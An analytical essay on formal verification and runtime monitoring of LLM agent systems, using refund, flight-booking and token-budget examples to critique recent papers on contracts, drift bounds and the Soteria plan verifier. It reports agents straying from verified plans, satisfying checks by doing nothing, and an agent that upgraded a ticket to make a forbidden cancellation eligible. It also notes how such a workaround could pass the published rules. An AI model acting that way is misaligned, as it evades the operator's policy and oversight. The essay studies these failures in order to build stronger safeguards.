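| Federated governance: several organisations accept shared rules | Agents of the shop and its couriers on one platform | The members can agree on it, but each controls only its own agents |
| Open environment: no central authority | The shop's agent and any agent that a customer uses | Nobody has to accept it |

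A shop can misjudge its tier if it designs an agent for human customers and assumes that it governs the whole system, because a customer may send an agent of their own. Reid and colleagues warn that the system then includes an independently governed agent and can fail in the ways found in the other tiers.

The proof of the refund ceiling can still hold when some participants are unknown. If the atomic tool is the only way to change "refunded", every change satisfies the guarantee, whoever requests it. The proof fails if an unknown participant can move money without using the tool, or if the property depends on that participant's choices.

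Listing the shared state is harder. Reid and colleagues talked to companies and found that few had deliberately connected their agents by mid-2026. But agents that work for different employees can affect one another through shared documents, calendars or code. For example, A might write "customer's identity confirmed" in an order's notes, and B might treat the note as permission to pay. The notes are then a shared variable, and a proof that lists only "refunded" and the price does not cover them.

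The shop can inspect its own agents, but it usually has only the courier's promise that the courier's agent will stay within a given limit. People keep such promises partly because they fear dismissal or legal liability. Reid and colleagues point out that these deterrents do not work on agents, whose identities may last only as long as a task, so the researchers want an identifiable party to be responsible for each agent. Liability may encourage the courier to control its agent, but it cannot prove that the agent will stay within the limit, which the parallel rule requires as a premise. If the agent exceeds the limit, the shop's proof is still valid but does not apply.

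### Messages in ordinary language

Agents can avoid sharing variables by sending messages, and Hoare designed a language for this in 1978. In it, a process can send a value to another only if each names the other and the value has the type the receiver expects. A message in English always has the right type, "text", so it passes the type check whether or not the receiver will understand it.

Reid and colleagues describe a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney and a hotel for two nights. The chatbot passes an accurate plain-text summary to a booking agent. The summary omits the departure airport and class of travel, so the booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport.

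Hoare's sequence rule explains the failure. The booking agent's precondition was that the request specify an airport and a class, and the chatbot's message did not satisfy it. Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which the message is a form with named fields. If the "departure airport" field is empty, the booking stops until the chatbot has asked the contractor.

A form makes part of the precondition checkable. A system can check that the field contains a real airport, but not that the contractor wants to leave from there. The same problem affects delegated authority. A request may have a field marked as approved by a manager, and Reid and colleagues note that agents tend to assume that requests from other agents are authorised. The payment tool would have to check the approval against a record that the requesting agent cannot write to.

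Reid and colleagues cite a study in which poor coordination caused roughly a third of multi-agent system failures, including cases where agents withheld information or did not ask for clarification. A structured handoff would prevent some of these failures, but people use language models for many tasks precisely because nobody can reduce the request to a form.

### Effects that no contract mentions

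In the refund example, the shop had at least stated the ceiling that its agents exceeded. Components can also satisfy all their contracts and still cause harm that none of the contracts cover.

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of their losses. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day. American market regulators investigated and described how automated programs had reacted to one another. An investment firm was using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, which are agreements tied to the future level of a share index. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought some of the contracts and resold them to one another, which increased the volume.

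The selling program sells 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. Suppose, with invented figures, that traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute. The program then sells 900 in the next minute. If fast traders pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 20,000, it sells 1,800, although nobody new wants to own them. The program meets its specification by keeping to 9%, and each fast trader meets its own by keeping to its limit on how many contracts it holds. Neither specification constrains the price, so a proof that both are met does not rule out a crash.

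Adding the price to the shared state would not be enough. Suppose every program could guarantee that each of its sales lowers the price by at most 0.1%. A run of 100 such sales could still lower the price by about 9.5%, since 0.999¹⁰⁰ is about 0.905. Limiting the change at each step limits the total change only if the number of steps is also limited.

Economists still disagree about how much the selling program contributed to the crash. But the futures exchange had a safeguard that acted on the market as a whole, pausing trading in the contracts for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. Reid and colleagues similarly conclude that some failures involving AI agents do not break down into failures of individual agents, so organisations have to govern the whole system. For a proof, this means that somebody has to state the system-level property, and some component has to be able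 to observe and enforce it.

Language-model agents can cause the same kind of trouble less noticeably. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system of four agents in which two got stuck asking each other for clarification. Each request may have been reasonable, but the exchange lasted eleven days and cost $47,000. The system had no limit on total spending.

### Budgets that add up

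Total spending is a system-level property that does follow from limits on individual agents. Ye and Tan require the budgets that an agent hands out to add up to no more than its own:

    b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

Suppose a coordinating agent has a budget of 100,000 tokens. It keeps 10,000 and gives three other agents 40,000, 30,000 and 20,000. The agent with 40,000 then keeps 15,000 and gives an assistant 25,000. If every agent stays within the part it kept, the group cannot use more than 100,000 tokens, because each delegation only divides an existing budget. By induction, this holds for any number of delegations.

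Budgets compose because they divide a shared resource into parts that do not overlap, as separation logic does with memory. Once budgets are set, one agent's use does not affect how much another may use. If the service that supplies the tokens enforces the limit, the coordinator does not need to know how an assistant works, which organisation runs it or what language it uses.

The shop could use the same method for refunds by splitting the 200 it has left to refund into separate allowances of 100 each for A and B. The ceiling would hold without an atomic section covering both agents, but neither agent could pay 150 even if the other paid nothing.

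Ye and Tan reduce this waste by returning unused budget to a shared pool. The pool is also shared state, so two coordinators could each see 40,000 tokens in it and each take 30,000, unless the check and the withdrawal happen as one atomic step. Their formula for the pool adds the reserve to the unused budgets of finished agents but does not subtract tokens already reallocated from the pool, so a program that followed it literally could allocate the same tokens twice.

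Ye and Tan tested delegation on 50 research topics with a chain of three agents and a total budget of 100,000 tokens. They found no violations of the conservation law, but this result covers the budgets the coordinator allocated, not the tokens the agents spent. One agent used 56,000 tokens from a budget of 40,000 before the system stopped it. The system can count the tokens used by a language model call only after the call has finished.

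The guarantee is therefore weaker than the law Ye and Tan state for consumption. If there are n agents and no call uses more than m tokens, each agent can exceed its budget by at most one call, so the total is at most B + n × m. To keep the total within B, an agent should start a call only if its remaining budget covers the most the call could use. This requires the model provider to enforce a maximum for each call.

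A budget is also a safety property, so agents can satisfy it without doing anything useful. In another experiment, pairs of agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 problems. Limits on tokens and on the number of attempts cut token use by 90%, and the success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. The drop in success rate was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to show that the limits did no harm.

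### The cost of checking several agents

Checking a property that is not a simple total may require a model of all the agents together. Model checking automatically searches such a model for violations of a formula. The model grows quickly as agents are added because any state of one agent can occur with any state of another. Two agents with 20 states each have 400 joint states, while ten have 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion.

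Dantas and colleagues collect theorems from earlier papers on how hard this is. Some concern alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which can express what a group of agents can bring about whatever the others do. An example is "the shop's two agents can keep refunds within the ceiling, whatever the customer's agent does".

| Question | Cost |
|---|---|
| Does one agent's model satisfy a fixed branching-time formula? | Polynomial in the size of the model |
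| Do several agents running together satisfy it? | PSPACE-complete in the size of their separate models |
| Can a group achieve an ATL goal if every agent sees the whole state? | Polynomial in the size of the joint model and the formula |
| Can it achieve a goal in ATL*, which allows more complicated conditions on whole runs? | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Can it achieve an ATL goal if agents see only part of the state but remember everything they have seen? | Undecidable |

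A PSPACE-complete problem is among the hardest that can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input. All known methods for solving one take exponential time in the worst case. Dantas and colleagues call PSPACE-complete problems strictly harder than polynomial-time ones, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. For a 2EXPTIME-complete problem, the time can grow as fast as an exponential of an exponential. The time for ATL is polynomial in the size of the joint model, but that model grows exponentially with the number of agents.

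Dantas and colleagues consider the undecidable case the realistic one, since language-model agents cannot see each other's internal reasoning. They are right that agents have this limited view, but the theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which real agents do not have. The theorem rules out only a method that works for every system and every goal. The rely-guarantee proof of the refund ceiling uses no joint model of the agents, and its formula is the same for two agents as for a thousand.

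Researchers have hardly begun to apply these methods to language-model agents. Only two of the 38 studies in the survey verify systems of several agents. One concerns robots in a factory and the other treats the language model as an arbitrary choice. Both combine the whole system into a single automaton, which can show whether the system could reach a bad state, but not which agents could have prevented it.

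## Replacing certainty with probability

Modelling an agent as an arbitrary choice describes what it may do, but not how often. Even if the agent pays 99% of entitled customers, the model cannot show this. Instead of claiming that Q always holds after the agent runs, the shop could make the weaker claim that Q holds with probability at least p, which may be easier to support.

The strength of a claim that the postcondition holds with probability p depends on where p comes from. If a program makes random choices with known probabilities, we can derive p from its code. For an agent built on a language model, people usually run the agent many times and estimate p from the results. A derived probability covers every starting state that satisfies the precondition, while an estimate covers only situations like those tested.

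### Tossing two coins

In 2002 Jerry den Hartog and Erik de Vink published a version of Hoare logic for programs that make random choices. As Apt and Olderog explain, the programs can include a statement S₁ ⊕ρ S₂, which runs S₁ with probability ρ and S₂ with probability 1 − ρ. Assertions can include ℙ(R), the probability that R holds. The new statement has its own rule:

| If these hold | then this holds |
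|---|---|
| {P} S₁ {Q} and {P} S₂ {Q′} | {P} S₁ ⊕ρ S₂ {Q ⊕ρ Q′} |

The postcondition Q ⊕ρ Q′ is a weighted average of the probabilities in Q and Q′, with weights ρ and 1 − ρ.

For example, this program tosses two fair coins and counts the heads in h, which starts at 0. The statement "skip" does nothing.

    (h := h + 1) ⊕½ skip;
    (h := h + 1) ⊕½ skip

| Moment | ℙ(h = 0) | ℙ(h = 1) | ℙ(h = 2) |
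|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tosses | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After one toss | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| After two tosses, if the last is heads | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| After two tosses, if the last is tails | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| After two tosses | ¼ | ½ | ¼ |

The bottom row is the average of the two rows above it. It proves that the program gets at least one head with probability ¾.

Suppose we replace the program's last line with h := 2 × h, so the second coin always copies the first. Each coin still lands heads half the time, but the probability of two heads rises from ¼ to ½. We can derive both results because the program text shows how the coins are related. Someone who knew only that each coin lands heads half the time could not work out the probability of two heads.

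A language model is also a program with known random steps, since it calculates a probability for each possible next token and then uses those probabilities to pick one at random. In principle, we could find the probability of a refund by adding up the probabilities of all the replies that lead to one. But with 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens. The shop also doesn't know how likely customers are to write each message. If it assumes only that a customer could write any message, it can guarantee only the lowest probability of a refund that any message produces, which may be zero.

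### Contracts that hold with some probability

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes contracts for agents whose behaviour is partly random. Each contract has four parts, shown in the table for the refund agent.

| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | The state before the agent starts | The order's record has loaded |
| Invariants | Every state during the session | Hard: refunded ≤ price. Soft: an entitled customer has received the refund |
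| Governance rules | Every action | Hard: never delete an order. Soft: keep each reply under 2,000 tokens |
| Recovery | What happens after the agent breaks a soft constraint | The software asks the agent to correct its reply |

A single violation of a hard constraint breaks the contract, but an agent may violate soft constraints for a short time. An agent "(p, δ, k)-satisfies" a contract over a session of a given length if, whenever the preconditions hold at the start:

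- with probability at least p, every hard constraint holds at every step;
- with probability at least p, whenever the share of soft constraints that hold drops below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

Here p is the minimum probability, δ is the share of soft constraints the agent may break without having to recover, and k is the number of steps it has to recover. Suppose a contract has ten soft constraints, with p = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and k = 3. If two soft constraints fail at step 20, at least nine of the ten must hold again at some point by step 23.

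Because δ applies to the soft constraints as a group, the agent can violate one of the ten forever. If that constraint is "an entitled customer has received the refund", the agent can satisfy the contract without ever issuing the refund. The shop can prevent this by setting δ to 0, which requires all ten constraints to hold again within three steps.

A probabilistic contract would weaken the refund ceiling. With p = 0.99, it would permit overpayment in one session out of 100, whereas the refund tool's check permits none. Probability is more useful for requirements that no check can enforce, such as paying customers who are entitled to a refund.

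### The drift bound

Bhardwaj also gives each agent a drift score D, from 0 to 1, for how far its behaviour has moved away from what the contract intends. The score combines the share of constraints the agent is breaking with the difference between its recent mix of actions and the mix in a reference session. The theory assumes that D changes over time as follows:

    rate of change of D = α − γD + random noise

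α is the rate at which the agent drifts without correction, and γ is the strength of the correction. If α = 0.02 and γ = 0.2, D tends to rise when it is below 0.1 and fall when it is above 0.1. Its long-run average is therefore D* = α/γ = 0.1.

This result is correct for the equation, but an agent may not follow the equation. It does so only if it drifts at a constant rate, the correction grows in proportion to D, and the noise stays the same size. The session must also last long enough for D to settle. Bhardwaj's condition for bounded drift, γ > α, guarantees only that D* is less than 1, already the highest possible score. A useful bound requires good estimates of α and γ.

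The experiments give the theory little support. In sessions of 12 turns, GPT-5.2's average score stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then doubled to 0.169 by the end. The score was at its highest when the sessions ended, so it had not visibly settled, though Bhardwaj takes the result as confirmation.

Turning off recovery should also weaken the correction and increase drift. When Bhardwaj tried this with four models, each model's average drift was the same to three decimal places with and without recovery. This suggests that recovery had no effect on drift. The exact agreement is surprising, because the paper describes the sessions as independent.

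### What the experiments measured

The paper's benchmark has 200 scenarios, each an invented record of five to eight steps with the violations already marked. The contract software found every marked violation, so it applies the contracts as intended. The test did not use a language model.

Language models took part in a separate set of 1,980 sessions, all based on ten financial-advice tasks. The main experiment used seven models and the other experiments used four. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether the agents had kept to the constraints.

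In half of the main experiment's sessions, the agents had the rules in their prompts, and software monitored them and asked for corrections. In the other half, they had no rules or corrections. Agents with contracts averaged 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session, depending on the model, while those without averaged 0 to 0.3. Bhardwaj argues that the contracts revealed violations that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. But Bhardwaj also says that the same evaluator checked both groups, so it should have found such violations in both.

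*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives a different account, in which the comparison group recorded almost no violations because it had no means of reporting them. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and neither shows that contracts improved the agents' behaviour.

The results for hard constraints are more encouraging. The average share of hard constraints that held rose from 83.8% to 88.2% for Mistral Large 3 and from 91.4% to 94.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. The other five models showed no significant change. These averages do not estimate p, because p requires every hard constraint to hold throughout a session. Even with a contract, Mistral Large 3 averaged 4.23 hard violations per six-turn session, so the share of its sessions with no hard violations could be far below 88%.

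### The arithmetic of chains

Small failure rates can add up over a long task. Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability 0.99, and the task succeeds only if every step does. If the steps are independent, the task succeeds with probability 0.99^n. Otherwise, its probability of success can be anywhere from max(0, 1 − 0.01n) to 0.99.

| Number of steps | Minimum | If independent | Maximum |
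|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.904 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.366 | 0.99 |

For example, in 1,000 runs each step fails ten times. If all the steps fail in the same ten runs, the other 990 runs succeed. If no two steps fail in the same run, ten steps ruin 100 runs and 100 steps ruin all 1,000. In general, for m steps with success probabilities p₁ to pₘ:

    max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ ℙ(all succeed) ≤ the smallest pᵢ

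Multiplying the steps' success probabilities is safe if they come from a proof. Suppose we have proved that each step succeeds with probability at least 0.99 from every state that satisfies its precondition, and that each success establishes the next step's precondition. Then earlier steps cannot reduce the next step's chance of success below 0.99, so all 100 steps of a 100-step task succeed with probability at least 0.99¹⁰⁰. Multiplying estimates is less safe because an estimate of 0.99 is only an average, and earlier steps may leave the agent in a state where the next step usually fails.

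Recovery can improve these odds, but only for soft constraints. In Bhardwaj's example, an agent breaks a constraint with probability 0.01 at each of 100 steps, and recovery repairs 95% of the violations. The probability that no violation goes unrepaired is then at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.95. The probability of no violations at all is still 0.37, which is the relevant figure when asking the agent to correct itself cannot undo the violation, such as when it has already paid out money.

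### Agents that fail together

Bhardwaj's first paper also multiplies probabilities for chains of agents. Five agents that each succeed with probability 0.95, joined by four handoffs that each succeed with probability 0.98, give a combined probability of 0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴, or about 0.71. This assumes that, after a proper handoff, an agent's success does not depend on how the previous agent worked.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the assumption on pairs of agents in which the first hands its work to the second. The agents carried out retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy, and ordinary code scored the results. The first agent always used Mistral Small 24B. The second used the same model, a smaller one from the same company, or one from another company. Each pairing ran 6,000 tasks.

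| Second agent's model | Both fail | Only the first fails | Only the second fails | Both succeed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 2,177 | 189 | 52 | 3,582 | about 780 |
| Ministral 8B | 2,289 | 66 | 757 | 2,888 | about 130 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1,987 | 289 | 225 | 3,499 | about 110 |

The odds ratio is the number of tasks on which both agents fail times the number on which both succeed, divided by the product of the number on which only the first fails and the number on which only the second fails. It would be about 1 if the agents failed independently. When both agents used the same model, they both failed on 90% of the tasks on which at least one failed.

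Multiplying the agents' success rates therefore underestimates how often a chain succeeds. When both agents used the same model, they both succeeded on 60% of tasks, whereas independence would predict 38%. The first paper had warned that sharing a model could make the multiplied figure too high.

The danger is greater when one agent serves as a backup for another. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. Anyone relying on the lower figure would greatly overestimate how useful the backup is.

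Two agents can fail together without sharing a model, since a task may be too hard for both, or a bad handoff may cause the second to fail. But agents that worked separately on the same task also tended to fail together. Changing one agent's model weakened the association between their failures in all three arrangements that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested, while taking the replacement from a different company made no consistent difference. They tried only one replacement from each company, and the models also differed in ability, so the experiment is not a good guide to choosing suppliers.

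### A guarantee without independence

Measuring how often agents succeed together can give a useful guarantee without assuming that their successes are independent. Suppose agents A, B and C each succeed on 60% of tasks. These rates alone don't guarantee that all three ever succeed on the same task, because the lower bound, 3 × 0.6 − 2, is negative.

Suppose we also know that each pair of agents succeeds together on 46.5% of tasks. The tasks where A and B both succeed and the tasks where A and C both succeed all fall within the 60% where A succeeds, so these two sets must overlap on at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33% of all tasks. All three agents therefore succeed together on at least 33% of tasks and at most 46.5%.

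Bhardwaj and colleagues' certificate applies the same idea to larger groups. A computer searches for the lowest rate of joint success that fits the measurements, with an allowance for sampling error. For four agents on 717 tasks, the certified minimum was 25% using the results for single agents and pairs, and 41% after adding those for groups of three. All four succeeded on 53% of the tasks. Counting these joint successes directly would have given a minimum of about 50%, so the certificate is most useful when nobody has tested the whole system together.

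Fitting a standard statistical model of dependence can be misleading. For the three agents above, one such model puts the rate of joint success at 39%, even if the true rate is 33%. In simulations of that case, a nominal 95% lower bound was correct only 36% of the time with 250 tasks. With 2,000 tasks it was correct 1% of the time, because the additional data moved the bound closer to the incorrect 39%.

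### What test runs can support

Suppose the refund agent completes 300 independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The shop can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, n runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, so showing that an agent fails less than once in a million runs would take about three million runs without a failure.

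Testing a whole task is usually better than testing its steps separately. For a task with 100 steps, 59 complete runs without a failure support a success rate of at least 95%. To reach the same conclusion from tests of separate steps, without assuming that the steps fail independently, a tester would have to show that each step fails less than 0.05% of the time. That takes about 6,000 runs per step without a failure, and more to allow for the chance that some of the 100 estimates are wrong.

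These calculations also assume that the shop sets the number of runs in advance. If it keeps checking the results and stops when they look good, it is more likely to approve a bad agent. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this problem with a method based on betting.

To test whether an agent succeeds more than 80% of the time, for example, the shop can start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.125 after each success and halve it after each failure. If each run has at most an 80% chance of success, whatever happened before, the score does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The shop can therefore check the score after every run and approve the agent if the score reaches 20. An agent that never fails needs 26 runs to pass, compared with 14 if the shop sets the number of runs beforehand.

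No statistical method extends the result to situations unlike those in the tests. Bhardwaj and colleagues limit their certificates to a particular mix of tasks, set of model versions and arrangement of agents, so upgrading a model invalidates the certificate. Even within the same mix, tests can miss rare cases. If one customer in 1,000 writes in a language that always makes the agent fail, 300 random test runs have a 74% chance of including no such customer.

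Observed behaviour may also fit several explanations that lead to different predictions. Suppose every test order cost 300, and the agent never refunded more than 300. It might be following the rule "never refund more than the price" or the rule "never refund more than 300". More tests at the same price could not show which, but an agent following the second rule might refund 250 on an order that cost 100.

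*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how an agent that acts on an internal model of the world could behave in a new environment, given its past behaviour. These bounds are a theoretical limit on what anyone can predict from behaviour alone.

An attacker can make even an accurate estimate irrelevant. If only one message in a million causes the agent to request too large a refund, ordinary customers will hardly ever send it, and 300 test runs will almost certainly miss it. But an attacker who discovers the message can send it every time. The refund tool's check would still block the overpayment.

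## Enforcing contracts while the agent runs

The refund tool's check stops an attacker because it tests the requested amount and ignores the reason for the request. Foster recommends this approach for agents in general: build a small mechanism that makes a harmful action impossible and prove that the mechanism works, rather than try to prove that a policy generator will never choose that action.

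### Safety envelopes

A safety envelope separates the states an agent may enter from those it must never enter. In Foster's notation, S is the set of all states and S_safe the set of acceptable ones. A policy π chooses each action on the basis of the history so far, meaning all previous observations and actions. The policy generator Π produces a policy for a goal G, using the agent's memory M, and may revise it at any time. The agent satisfies the envelope if:

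    for every policy π that Π may generate,
    every state reachable under π is in S_safe

For the refund agent, S_safe contains the states in which 0 ≤ refunded ≤ price.

A direct proof would have to cover every policy the language model could produce, for any goal, memory and history. Foster warns that this may be intractable, or possible only vacuously. He gives no example of a vacuous proof, but one would be a proof that an agent whose only tool looks up orders never exceeds the refund ceiling, because that agent can't pay refunds.

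Putting the check in the refund tool makes the claim easy to prove, and the claim is still useful because the agent can pay refunds. The proof treats the agent's decisions as arbitrary choices, so the only code to verify is two comparisons and an addition. Foster relates this to the old computer security principle of keeping the trusted computing base small. The trusted computing base is the part of a system that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, such as a sandbox, a spending limit or a monitor. Every route to the protected effect must pass through it, which is why the unchecked transfer tool could bypass the refund ceiling.

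### What a monitor can enforce

In 2000 Fred Schneider proved that a monitor that can only halt runs can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor can base its decision only on the steps it has seen, so if it halts one run after ten steps, it must also halt every other run that begins with the same ten steps. If it halts exactly the runs that would violate some property, then every violating run must have a finite opening part that no continuation can repair, which is the definition of a safety property.

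Monitors for agents usually block a single call and let the run continue. But blocking can only prevent actions, so it cannot make an agent pay an approved refund. A monitor that watches one run at a time also cannot tell whether two customers who returned identical orders were treated equally.

A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. One example is "the shop pays within ten days", because the monitor cannot stop time from passing.

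Blocking a call can also leave people worse off than before the agent started. Suppose a passenger wants to change flights, and the agent cancels the old booking first. If the monitor then blocks the new booking because the payment card is not in the passenger's profile, the passenger is left without a flight even though the agent has broken no rule.

### Planning before the first call

Soteria (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid such dead ends. It makes the agent write a plan and checks that plan before the agent calls any tool, then monitors every call.

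Soteria needs preparation for each kind of work, such as airline bookings. A language model reads the company's policy and the descriptions of its tools, and drafts a formal version. People check the draft against the policy clause by clause, correct it and add missing rules. This took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks in the study and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules.

Each tool gets a contract with a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its outputs. A payment tool, for instance, might require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number. Other rules concern the whole trace. An airline that forbids cancelling a reservation after the passenger has flown part of it might have this rule:

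    for every call c to cancel,
    there is an earlier call d to check_no_flown
    with d.reservation = c.reservation and d.result = true

Another rule requires a refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the reservation, so that the agent cannot invent it. To check this, Soteria records which tools' results contributed to each variable.

When a customer makes a request, the language model writes a plan as a set of stages. Each stage makes at most one tool call and then moves to another stage, sometimes depending on a condition. The researchers give an example for cancelling a reservation, which in simplified form is:

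    LOOKUP:       resv := get_reservation(id); go to CHECK_AGE
    CHECK_AGE:    hours := hours_since(resv.booked); go to CHECK_RULES
    CHECK_RULES:  if hours ≤ 24 go to DO_CANCEL else go to NOT_PERMITTED
    DO_CANCEL:    cancel(id); go to DONE

The plan correctly enforces the rule that customers may cancel only within 24 hours of booking, but it never checks whether the passenger has already flown.

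### How the verifier finds the missing check

Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, an automatic verifier in the tradition of Hoare logic. For each stage, it calculates an assertion that must hold whenever the plan reaches that stage. At DO_CANCEL, for example, the assertion includes the postconditions of the two earlier tool calls and the condition hours ≤ 24.

Dafny uses these assertions for three checks. One is that every tool's precondition follows from the assertion at the stage that calls it. Another is that the plan cannot get stuck. If the plan cancelled when hours < 24 and refused when hours > 24, it would have no next step for a booking exactly 24 hours old. The plan above passes because "else" covers every remaining case.

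The last check is that every path obeys the rules about the trace. For this, Soteria adds history variables to the proof, as in the earlier example with "checked" and "cancelled". They record each relevant call, its inputs, its result and its position in the sequence. On the path that cancels the reservation, they change as follows:

| Stage reached | Calls to cancel | Calls to check_no_flown |
|---|---|---|
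| LOOKUP | none | none |
| CHECK_AGE | none | none |
| CHECK_RULES | none | none |
| DO_CANCEL | none | none |
| DONE | one | none |

At DONE, the rule requires an earlier flown-status check for each cancellation. The path to DONE has one cancellation and no check, so the assertion is false and Dafny rejects the plan. The path to NOT_PERMITTED satisfies the rule because it contains no cancellation.

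Soteria returns the failed rule to the language model, which tries again, up to eight times. The repaired plan has to call check_no_flown after the lookup and cancel only if the result is "true". If the plan made the call but ignored the result, Dafny would still reject it, because the result could be "false".

Plans cannot return to an earlier stage, so the verifier does not need to find an invariant for such a loop. The model can also reuse plans that Soteria has already verified for standard procedures, such as cancelling or refunding. A larger plan that includes them relies only on their contracts, as a program relies on the contract of a routine it calls. In a test with GPT-5.4 mini, 65 of 68 plans passed verification when the model could reuse these smaller plans, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write everything itself.

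### Checking each call

Verifying a plan does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. The language model that carries out the task is given the remaining steps of the plan but can call any tool. Sometimes every attempt at a plan also fails verification, and Soteria proceeds with the best one it has.

The monitor checks each proposed call before it runs. It tests the tool's precondition, adds the call to the record of the run so far, and checks whether the updated record breaks a rule. If the agent tries to cancel a reservation without checking its flown status, the monitor blocks the call and returns a message naming the missing check. The agent can then run the check and, if the answer is "true", try the cancellation again. The monitor doesn't need a theorem prover because it has the actual values and only has to search a list of past calls.

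After each call, the monitor also tests the result against the tool's postcondition. If the test fails, Soteria stops the run, because the plan's proof relied on a contract that has turned out to be wrong.

Soteria has a stricter mode that allows only the calls in the plan. Suppose a customer who is cancelling one reservation also asks about another. Looking up the other reservation breaks no rule, so the normal mode allows it, but the strict mode blocks it because it is not in the plan.

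### How well it worked

The researchers tested Soteria on 207 tasks from three benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks, τ²-Airline and τ²-Retail, simulate customer service, with a language model playing the customer. From the third, Toolathlon, the researchers chose 43 tasks that involve files, documents and command lines. They used four models and compared Soteria with an unguarded agent, a language-model judge and two rule-based monitors, one of them Bhardwaj's contract software.

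Soteria achieved 100% conformance with every model on every benchmark, while no baseline exceeded 93%. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models. Soteria had no violations, so its two measures are the same.

| Benchmark | Unguarded, counting all completed tasks | Best baseline, without violations | Soteria, without violations |
|---|---|---|---|
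| τ²-Airline | 64.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| τ²-Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

The large improvement on retail tasks came mostly from making the agent act. Without Soteria, Opus often gathered everything it needed and then passed the customer to a human employee. It made the expected database change in 57% of the tasks that required one, compared with 100% when it had a plan that named the change.

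On Toolathlon, Soteria had the highest rate of success without violations, but it completed fewer tasks than the unguarded agent. Which result matters more depends on how much harm breaking the rules causes. One rule requires the agent to read each file back after writing it, and breaking that rule does no harm if the file is correct.

To measure what each component contributed, the researchers added them one at a time and tested two smaller models on the airline tasks. Each cell shows the result for GPT-5.4 mini, then Gemini 3 Flash.

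| Configuration | Conformance | Completed | Completed without violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74%, 54% | 54%, 58% | 44%, 32% |
| With verification | 80%, 56% | 56%, 56% | 46%, 32% |
| With reusable plans as well | 80%, 58% | 54%, 62% | 50%, 38% |
| With the monitor as well | 100%, 100% | 60%, 62% | 60%, 62% |

Verification alone raised conformance by only 6 points for one model and 2 for the other, because agents departed from their plans. The monitor removed the remaining violations without reducing the number of tasks the agents completed.

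Most of the results come from a single run of each task. When the researchers repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4 mini, allowing only three attempts to repair a plan, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, one of the rule-based monitors, averaged 48.0%. Their confidence intervals overlapped, so the advantage in task success is uncertain for this model. Soteria also costs more to run in conversations, because it makes a new plan after each customer message. An airline task with Opus cost about 80 cents with Soteria and 32 cents with the unguarded agent.

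### What 100% conformance means

As with Agent-C, the monitor enforces the same rules that define conformance. For a rule it can check before each call, 100% conformance therefore shows that the software works, but not that the rules match the airline's policy.

He and colleagues also changed the rules during the study, correcting some they had encoded wrongly and adding missing ones as they audited the results. This is sensible engineering, but the test therefore does not show how well rules written in advance would have worked.

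One of their examples reveals a possible gap. An unguarded agent was trying to cancel a reservation that did not qualify, so it upgraded the passenger to business class, which made the reservation eligible, and then cancelled it. The researchers regard this as a workaround that the policy does not permit. Their monitor would have blocked the cancellation because the agent had not checked the flown status. But the published rules on changes and cancellations appear to allow the same workaround if the agent checks the flown status and looks up the reservation again after the upgrade. The run would then count as fully conformant.

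The rule about reading files back is different because it requires a future action, and the monitor cannot block something the agent fails to do. Soteria proves that every successful path through a verified plan includes this step, and checks for it when the task ends, but the agent can leave the plan. For rules of this kind, the 100% result describes how the agents behaved in these tests and is not a guarantee. The Gemini 3 Flash agent wrote fewer files under Soteria, 62 compared with 281, so it had fewer chances to break the rules about writing.

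An agent can also achieve high conformance by accomplishing nothing. On Toolathlon, AgentSpec reached 93% conformance with GPT-5.4 mini, but the agent completed no tasks without a violation.

The proofs about plans assume that every tool meets its contract. If the airline's database is an hour out of date, check_no_flown might return "true" for a passenger who is already in the air. The result has the right form and the trace satisfies the rule, so neither Dafny nor the monitor can detect the mistake.

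### Does blocking stop agents from finishing?

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a study of two smaller models, seems to contradict Soteria's results. It reports that a verifier intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and successfully. Dantas and colleagues call this the most consequential finding from a single study in their survey and summarise it as "Enforcement reduces SSR", where SSR is the share of tasks completed safely.

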